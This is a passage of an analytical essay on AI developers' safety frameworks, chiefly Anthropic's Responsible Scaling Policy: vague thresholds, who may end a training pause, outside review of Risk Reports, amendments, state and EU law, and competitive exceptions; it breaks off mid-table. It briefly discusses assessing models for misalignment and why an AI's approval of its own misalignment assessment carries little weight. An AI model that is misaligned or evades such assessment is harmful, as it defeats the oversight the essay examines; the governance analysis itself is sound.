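In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade in that category. OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The seven reviewers found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative, which left the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. One recommendation to Anthropic was to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

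The institute also criticised the companies' recent proposals for a joint pause for not defining what would trigger the pause, what would lift it or who would decide. The criticism is fair, though part of it applies to the institute's own open letter of March 2023.

Vague wording can also protect a company in court. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The prospect of fines now gives every large developer a reason to word its commitments vaguely so that they are harder to break, though this may not be why any particular company wrote loosely.

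One of their examples shows how easily a company can drop a precise threshold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

### Lists that go out of date

A precise rule, by contrast, goes out of date as the technology changes. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. The original autonomy tasks were fragile too. One required a working copy of Anthropic's API, and the company noted at the time that it would have to rewrite the task if the API changed much.

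Anthropic gave a similar reason in October 2024 for replacing its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what they had to achieve. It wanted to be able to adapt the safeguards as it learned more.

Numerical thresholds need revising as well. The October 2024 policy included a threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic put at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute in a year. In 2026 it used a different measure, a doubling of the usual rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows 9× in a year, a doubling means two years' growth in one, or 81×. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July.

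The July revision addressed a case that the numerical threshold had left unclear, in which AI makes research much faster but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". People still have to estimate the normal rate of progress and judge whether AI caused any change from it.

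Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, and wrote in February 2026 that capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

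By July 2026, Anthropic considered a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for models that did not yet exist, and kept the ASLs only as names for safeguards already in use. For future capabilities, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should argue that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require restrictions that are hard to get round and precautions against opportunistic theft.

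This has advantages over a list of required tasks. A developer can't pass by completing tasks that miss the danger. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning in its Risk Reports, where other people can criticize it, as METR has done. They couldn't challenge a completed checklist in the same way.

Anthropic has not defined what counts as a strong argument. It acknowledges that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may be very different from another's. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist and have that power, a developer that wants to resume can decide for itself whether its argument is adequate.

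Karnofsky goes further than the complaint about outdated lists. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Outdated lists don't support so large a change, because they can be updated, as cities update their building codes.

### One condition written three ways

Anthropic wrote its 2023 condition on theft both as a list of measures and as an outcome. Campos would have wanted a probability as well, such as 1 in 1,000.

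| Form | Condition for resuming | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | The company stores sensitive weights centrally, keeps outside services from accessing them directly, enforces cryptographic signatures on software and sweeps its premises for intruders | Whether the company has done each of these things | Whether they would stop a capable thief |
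| Outcome | Non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights | Whether a team of hired attackers succeeds | How many failed attacks show that theft is "unlikely" |
| Risk probability | The chance that non-state attackers steal the weights is below 1 in 1,000 a year | Whether the published estimate is under the limit, and whether other forecasters agree | Whether the estimate is right |

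If the resumption criteria were a list of required safeguards, two auditors would mostly agree on whether a company had met them. But the pause would end when the company finished the last item, even if attackers had meanwhile found a method that nobody anticipated when writing the list.

Defining the criterion by its outcome lets the company replace old defences with better ones, and outsiders can test the result. Suppose a hired team makes 30 attempts to steal the weights and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and the team is as good as real thieves, this shows with 95% confidence that a single attempt has less than about a 10% chance of success. That would be enough to resume training if "unlikely" means 1 in 10, but if it means 1 in 1,000, the test would need about 3,000 failed attempts. The "strong argument" standard is also open to interpretation, though it requires the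 company to explain its choice.

Stating a probability would settle that dispute and let the public know what risk the company is taking on the public's behalf. It would also make any later retreat easier to see, because a company can relax its reading of "unlikely" without altering a word, but everyone would notice if it changed 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

However, waiting to see whether a theft occurs would be a poor way to check the number. The chance of five years without a theft is 99.5% if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and still 59% if it is 1 in 10. A skilled thief might also leave no trace. Outsiders would have to examine the reasoning behind the estimate, much as they would with a strong argument.

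A company could combine a risk limit, a test of its safeguards and a list of required controls. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards, and using a model of how the harm could happen to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. To address theft of its model, the company might limit the chance of theft to 1 in 1,000 a year, have a named outside team attempt break-ins, and publish a dated list of controls so that auditors could confirm between those tests that nothing had lapsed. Someone would still have to judge whether, for example, 30 failed break-ins were enough to show that the risk was within the limit.

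## Who can lift the pause or change its terms

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, would decide whether 30 failed break-ins are enough to end a pause. In October 2024 the company appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Amodei and Kaplan are co-founders and help run the business that a pause would interrupt.

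Others have some part in the decision, including the board of directors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers. Most have a right to know what the executives decided, but very few can reject it.

### The executives, the board and the trust

Under the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic's staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on whether its safeguards met the required standard. Both went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination". If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the trust. Directors and trustees could object, but the executives did not need their agreement.

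The same two people, the officer and the chief executive, would have ended a pause by judging that the missing security was in place and "sufficient for the model". They could also approve interim measures, and had only to share their plan with the board and the trust. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of either one, even though their own plans depended on the answer, and clarify the wording later.

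Anthropic's July 2026 version keeps this arrangement but loosens the timing. Staff write a Risk Report that covers several models, and the same two executives decide whether it is adequate and what the company may train or deploy. They must then "promptly" tell the board and the trust, but Anthropic no longer promises to do this before it acts on a decision, so directors may only learn of it afterwards. Because Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, staff can also start using a new model between reports, and the next report then discusses whether that decision still looks reasonable.

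The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. When the company set it up, it gave the trustees the power to choose some of its directors and, in time, a majority of them. Their part in the scaling policy is smaller:

| Decision (July 2026 policy) | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate, and what to train or deploy | Decide | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
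| The same decision, when the case rests heavily on risks that other developers already impose | Need approval | Must approve | Must approve |
| Whether to have outsiders review a Risk Report | May arrange a review | Can trigger one in some cases | Can require one |
| Who the outside reviewers are | Company selects them | Consulted | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Propose | Must approve | Consulted |

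The trustees can block a decision if the policy requires their approval, but if Anthropic only has to consult the trust, it can go ahead against their advice. Before February 2026, the policy never required their approval. The rewrite that month gave them a veto over decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk, and in April Anthropic let them demand an outside review and reject a proposed reviewer.

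The trust can reject a reviewer but not a new policy, which leaves a gap in its powers. If the trustees refused to approve a Risk Report, the executives could propose a version of the policy that no longer required the trustees' approval, and the board could adopt it after consulting them. The trust's main protection against this is its power over who sits on the board. But replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to dispute one decision, and it would be nearly useless in an argument over a six-week pause.

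The veto also depends on someone deciding that marginal risk plays "a major role" in the company's case. Anthropic has not assigned that decision to anyone, but it has made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting the policy. The officer may therefore have to decide whether their own decision needs a vote. GovAI suggested a simpler rule requiring the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability. This would add little work and be much harder to evade.

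GovAI also reports that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. That incentive is an argument against letting executives alone decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whichever policy they are applying. The best argument for letting them decide is that they know the models best and can act fast, while a board that had to vote on each pause might stop too late.

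Amodei could begin his November pause at once because Anthropic had made explicit in April 2026 that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. But the policy has no procedure for ending a pause of this kind, and his only published condition, as Johnson reported it, is that "we" should be satisfied by January. The policy does not require him to ask the board, the trust or an outside reviewer whether they are satisfied too.

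Employees are the other check inside the company. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 it narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports, which had gone to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people, explaining that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Staff outside that group get a minimally redacted version, which may leave out evidence that matters to the risk assessment.

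About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic could pass even if the two executives signed a badly mistaken report, as long as they signed it on time and sent it to the right people.

### What outside reviewers can do

The February 2026 rewrite introduced external review of Risk Reports. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each declare that the omissions are that extensive. Otherwise, a review happens only if the company volunteers or the trust asks for one.

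A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to the people who do the review and their superiors, who also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers see nearly the whole report and may publish criticism of it, of Anthropic's redactions and of the company's conduct during the review. Anthropic can impose restrictions on them only to protect confidential information.

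The timetable weakens the review. Reviewers receive a report after the executives have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so a review could appear five weeks after the decision it concerns. The policy does not require the company to wait for the review, answer it or change course. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

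An outside reviewer cannot keep a pause in place, but can make it embarrassing for a company to end one. Anthropic wants the public and its own employees to take reviewers' judgements seriously, and a company that restarted training a week after METR had called the risk high would be under pressure to explain why. This influence may be considerable, but it depends on what reviewers see and what they may publish.

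Two rounds of review in autumn 2026 give some idea of both. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy does not allow such a veto in a formal review, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

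METR then got much deeper access, but this time the limit was on what it could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help anyone trying to do the same. But the redactions mean that readers mostly can't check METR's reasoning. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, though a smaller one than the word "independent" may suggest.

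On the same day, 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came almost four months after that date, which would have been too late if crossing the threshold had been supposed to start a pause.

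The August report has one more reviewer, Claude, whose comments on the misalignment assessment have their own section. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss. But the assessment is about whether models like Claude can be trusted, so Claude's approval can't count for much.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated the day before, the company did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects of its research as well as what it has observed, and the company had based its decision on future models.

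This makes it unclear how the rule on external review applies. The rule covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has crossed the threshold without naming a model that did. One reading is that no existing model counts as highly capable, so the next Risk Report needs no outside review. Another is that the company has met the condition, so the rule covers every later report on its strongest models. Anthropic lists external review among its plans for this threshold, but that list summarizes commitments it makes elsewhere. The Responsible Scaling Officer also resolves these questions.

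### Changing the condition instead of meeting it

Amending the policy is one of the four exits from a pause. The amendments of October 2024 show how it would work, although Anthropic was not pausing at the time:

| 2023 rule | October 2024 rule | Anthropic's reason | What it would do to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance decide whether a model is near the next level | Staff make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often | Replaces a result with an argument, which executives judge |
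| Passing half the autonomy tasks requires ASL-3 safeguards | Passing a similar checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation | These abilities do not call for ASL-3 after all | Removes the ground for stopping |
| ASL-3 safeguards include a list of specific measures | Safeguards must achieve stated outcomes | The company can adapt as it learns more | Lets training resume without a listed measure, if executives think something else does the job |

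Under the autonomy rule, for example, if a model had passed three of the five tasks in September 2024, Anthropic would have had to stop training until it had ASL-3 containment measures, which it was still building. On 15 October, with the amendment in force, the same result would have required further tests, but Anthropic could have continued training without adding security for the model weights.

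Anthropic's reasons are respectable. It had set the autonomy trigger as a stopgap while it worked out what the threat was, and it would make little sense to keep it forever. But Papadatos of SaferAI could have accepted all this and still complained that the company was asking for trust.

Some of the evidence for his complaint comes from Anthropic. When the company published the new version, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the old one. It had run one round of tests late, and it doubled the interval between rounds. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks when the old policy was unclear about whether that required an update, and it removed the ambiguity. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and the new policy dropped the buffer. Some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason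 step by step or taking the best of several answers, and the company began to track these gaps.

Anthropic changed the rule in every case but the last, where it mainly changed its own practice. By its account, none of the lapses was serious, and outsiders would probably not have known about most of them if the company had not disclosed them. But Anthropic concluded that it needed "more flexibility" along with better tracking of compliance, as one would expect from an organisation that assesses its own work, whereas a regulator might have concluded that the company should start its tests a week earlier.

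Anthropic has amended the policy more often since October 2024. It had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in the four and a half months from 24 February. Most of the later revisions were small, and a couple gave outsiders more power. Others loosened commitments. For example, the company withdrew its promise to define the next safety level in advance, and shortly before the ASL-3 security standard took effect, it excluded more insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand.

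Anthropic can also give less notice of changes than before. In 2024, it promised to publish them before they took effect, but the July 2026 policy allows it to publish them on the day they take effect. There is no waiting period and no special rule for changes made during a pause. To make amendment a less convenient way out of a pause, the company could apply any looser rule only to models it has not yet started to train, or delay such rules for three months. It has adopted neither measure, although either would leave it free to correct mistakes.

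### What other developers have promised

Anthropic is not unusual in keeping these decisions for itself. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies of their own. They differ in how firmly they call for a halt, but all of them let the developer decide when to resume:

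| Text | When the developer halts | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | When it cannot keep a model's risks below thresholds that it has set | When it assesses that the remaining risks are below those thresholds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | At "High" capability, it does not deploy the model without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical" capability, it halts further development | At "High", when its leadership accepts that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm; at "Critical", when it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard |
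| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | When a model triggers an early warning and the available protections may not be enough, it may put deployment or development on hold | When it can apply adequate protections; for release, an internal body must accept the safety case |

OpenAI's clause on Critical capability is the clearest instruction to stop. One such capability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. The clause is less clear about when the halt ends. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume once it has written down what Critical safeguards are, although OpenAI's general rule also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI writes the standard in either case. An internal safety group advises, leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule leadership.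 OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections.

DeepMind commits to less. Its response "may" involve a hold, so it could skip the hold and still follow its policy. The first version of the policy, from May 2024, was only a little firmer, committing DeepMind to either put deployment or development on hold or take additional steps, such as running more precise tests.

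The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the three. In the extreme case, the companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model, with no exception for what competitors do. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy since February 2026, in which the company declines to commit unilaterally to the measures it thinks would keep catastrophic risks low. In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as helping to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but the July 2026 version does not mention them. No one is responsible for flagging the discrepancy, since the signatories agreed to no penalty or supervisor and each set its own thresholds.

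### What the law adds

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek fines if a developer violates its framework. If the framework contained a clear pause clause and the developer kept training in violation of it, the state could sue. SB 53 is the closest American law comes to an enforceable RSP, but developers can get around it in several ways.

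The law does not require the developer to include a pause clause. The developer must describe how it assesses risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It can change the framework at any time without official approval, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic has promised to publish by the day a change takes effect, which is stricter than the law.

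Anthropic calls its RSP a voluntary framework and handles its legal duties in separate documents, one of which GovAI identifies as its Frontier Compliance Framework. California therefore probably cannot directly enforce a promise that appears only in the RSP. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general would have a case if Anthropic announced that it had met a condition for resuming when it knew it hadn't. He probably would not have one if Anthropic sincerely decided that the condition had been too strict, since the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

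Even a successful case would lead to a fine that is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Some companies would still make some effort to avoid the publicity.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A state court might then have had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, whatever the company's policy said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now mostly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

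The European Union is the only place where the halt does not depend on a company choosing to write one into its policy. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess them again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Each company still defines "acceptable" and decides whether the risks meet that definition, but it must justify its criteria and show the EU's AI Office its framework, largely unredacted, including any update within five working days.

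The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

So the Commission could in effect prolong a pause on release, at least in Europe, by refusing to accept a company's view that its model was now safe. It is much less clear what it could do about a training run in the United States or a model that a company uses only to build the next one. The Commission could not forbid a company to rewrite its policy, but it could treat a bad rewrite as evidence that the company was failing in its legal duties. A signatory that disliked the code could leave it and try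 to show compliance in some other way.

Investors also have a little leverage. Anthropic made its November statement about the research threshold in an amended prospectus, as Zinner noted, and American companies can be liable for misleading people in a prospectus. That gives the company a good reason to describe a threshold accurately but not to stop when it reaches one, and shareholders may well prefer that it continue.

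In June 2026, Anthropic itself called for governments to be able to block risky models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators. They should learn far more than a reviewer who reads a finished report, but their access does not let them stop a training run. Amodei describes his company's recent measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. Congress has not passed a law of the kind he wants, and neither California nor the EU requires Anthropic to get permission before pretraining starts in January.

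## Competition as a reason not to pause

Unless a government makes all developers stop together, a company that pauses has to expect some rivals to continue. When ARC Evals proposed RSPs in September 2023, it recognized that careful developers might slow down to avoid risks while careless ones moved ahead as fast as they could. In that case, RSPs would fail to reduce the danger and might even increase it.

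### Exceptions for dangerous rivals

ARC Evals' remedy, set out on METR's page on RSPs, was to write some flexibility into the policies. A developer could in some circumstances go on scaling past its own limits if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high. It would first have to exhaust the other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would also take on several duties:

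- It would keep working with governments on immediate limits that applied to every developer, including itself.
- It would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.
- It would make clear that AI systems, its own among them, posed a catastrophic risk now and not in some hypothetical future.
- It would be accountable for the decision to proceed.

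The developer would still have to test its models rigorously. It would also have a strong reason to work on safeguards, since good ones would spare it from making such an announcement.

Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause, the last of the four ways a pause could end, was much narrower. It required a "clearly bad actor", an imminent catastrophe, and a defence in which AI would be useful. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have met these conditions. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

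In October 2024, Anthropic used a footnote to broaden the exception, which no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the danger itself. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

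The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a similar exception. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two companies following this rule could not weaken each other's safeguards very far, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But a third company with hardly any safeguards could still allow both to relax theirs considerably.

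### Whether every company is a white knight

Campos called ARC Evals' proposal the "white knight clause", because it lets a company that considers itself good build dangerous systems on the grounds that worse companies are building them. He accepted that some developers were safer than others, but doubted that any would see itself as the bad one. The commitment would restrain nobody if every developer could use the exception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all argue that they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and the French company Mistral could argue that they were preventing a few companies from controlling AI.

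He also thought the duty to inform the authorities would be a weak deterrent, because a government that has left a company to act as the rescuer is probably not paying enough attention to punish it. In any case, he didn't think it was a company's place to decide to increase catastrophic risk for everyone else. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

The best reply is that a company may also abandon a rule that has no exception. Karnofsky made part of this case in an essay on if-then commitments, which he quoted in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that nearly every way of reducing AI risk can put responsible developers at a disadvantage if others ignore it. A company that feels forced to choose between its rule and its competitive position will probably rewrite the rule. If the rule already includes an exception, outsiders can at least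 hold the company to the exception's conditions. Few companies, even those that believe they are virtuous, would want to tell their staff and regulators that their own product might soon cause a catastrophe.

But this works only if the company has to make the admission. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thought the 2023 wording reflected an overestimate of how much the world would learn about the danger from capability tests. In biology, for example, Anthropic had been unable to show either that the risk was low or that it was high. He called this situation a "grey zone" and expected it to last a long time.

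A company in the grey zone can honestly say that it doesn't know whether its scaling is unsafe, so it might never have to make the announcement that was supposed to stop it from using the exception lightly. Karnofsky said he would now tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risk. The softer language may be more accurate, but it makes Campos's objection harder to answer.

### The end of the unilateral commitment

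In February 2026, Anthropic made competition a central part of its policy. It said that earlier versions had required it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would "set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

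Anthropic called this a collective action problem, meaning that a group might do better if all its members held back, but no member wants to do so alone. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but was changing the policy because it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky explained that Anthropic did not want to wait because its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities that called for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that by this stage the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic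 said that governments had moved slowly and had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, whereas Karnofsky wrote that it was mainly about correcting design flaws. He added that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that getting responsible developers to slow down unilaterally was never part of his idea of an RSP. A law or an agreement that bound every developer should allow Anthropic to restore its old commitment if collective action is the main obstacle, but it might not if the main obstacle is that nobody can write good binding rules in advance.

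The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is easiest to see in three of the capabilities it covers:

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends that every leading developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
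| Helping expert teams to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards or misuse stolen weights |
| Automating AI research | Start ambitious security projects, keep central logs of AI development and have AI check them, assess alignment systematically, and try hard to break its own safeguards | Neither states nor company insiders, up to the chief executive, can use the models to cause a catastrophe much more easily, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

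Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is therefore widest for some of the most dangerous models.

The recommended level of security also depends on competition. Anthropic thinks developers should defend their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. An international agreement could therefore make the safeguards cheaper and weaken the reason to race.

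GovAI's analysis describes the rewrite of Anthropic's policy as a change of baseline. The company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it now keeps the weaker safeguards by default, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones.

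Anthropic also removed its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This ended its unilateral commitment to pause but did not weaken any protection already in use. GovAI pointed out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out the more modest plans it still sets itself.

### When Anthropic would still delay

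An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. Two of them can lead to a delay in development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What starts a delay | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, but it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It can make the argument, or it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
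| Rivals have strong safeguards | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs | It matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Nothing requires a delay, though Anthropic will try hard to match the safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost | Not applicable |

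When Anthropic is in the lead, a delay can end without any improvement in safeguards. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs nine months to finish the protections that would support a strong argument. If it pauses development, its competitors catch up, and it loses its significant lead before the sixth month ends. It may then resume development with the protections unfinished. A careless rival could shorten the delay further by speeding up.

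None of the four exits from a pause in the 2023 policy worked like this. Tying the delay to a lead makes some sense if a lone pause is useful only while nobody else is close, and six months of work on safeguards is better than none. But the length of the delay then depends on the size of the lead, which may have nothing to do with how long the safety problem takes to solve. Anthropic has also not said how large a lead must be to count as significant.

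Anthropic's commitment to match rivals' safeguards applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong ones. If five companies are close to a highly capable model and one of them is careless, Anthropic does not have to delay. Presumably it could also end a delay if a careless company caught up, although the appendix does not cover that case. Since Anthropic expects to lead the industry in safety, it may seldom be behind a group of competitors that are all careful.

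That leaves out the situation people worry about most, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, even if its own safeguards are also inadequate. It also warns that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" that no competitor is close will be hard to get.

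If only one rival has a better safeguard, Anthropic need only make a significant effort to match it. GovAI still considered this a valuable addition because it could encourage companies to compete on safety, and hoped that others would copy it. But Anthropic can leave out a measure that would cost it more than it cost the rival, even if the measure would do a lot of good.

Anthropic's clarification of April 2026 does not fill these gaps. Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" stopping development or deployment to make its models safer even when the appendix did not oblige it to, but it set no other condition that would require it to stop.

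### Adding a little to a large risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a developer adds to what other developers' systems already impose. In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Since February 2026, it has allowed itself to argue that the risk from its systems is relatively low given the risk that others unavoidably create.

Anthropic must disclose more if it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that total. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if it thinks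 it adds little to the total.

These duties preserve part of what ARC Evals asked for in 2023. Anthropic has to describe its campaigning, but it does not have to show that it has exhausted every alternative or tell the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

The strength of the marginal-risk argument depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can already get all the help they need from a rival's unprotected model, one more unprotected model may make little difference. The argument is weaker for misaligned models, because each developer's system adds another chance of something going wrong. Suppose five developers each impose a 2% risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that the other four already impose about 8%, but if they all go ahead on that basis, the total is about 10%.

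If a developer adds little risk, its pause will remove little risk. To conclude that the pause would do harm, the developer also has to believe that its rivals will become more dangerous when it stops.

### Two developers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this belief. A careful developer and a careless one are both building advanced models. If both continue, the careful one has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years and the careless one has a 6% chance. The combined risk is roughly the sum, about 8%. If the careful developer paused to improve its safeguards, its own risk would fall to 0.5%.

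| What happens | Careful developer | Careless developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
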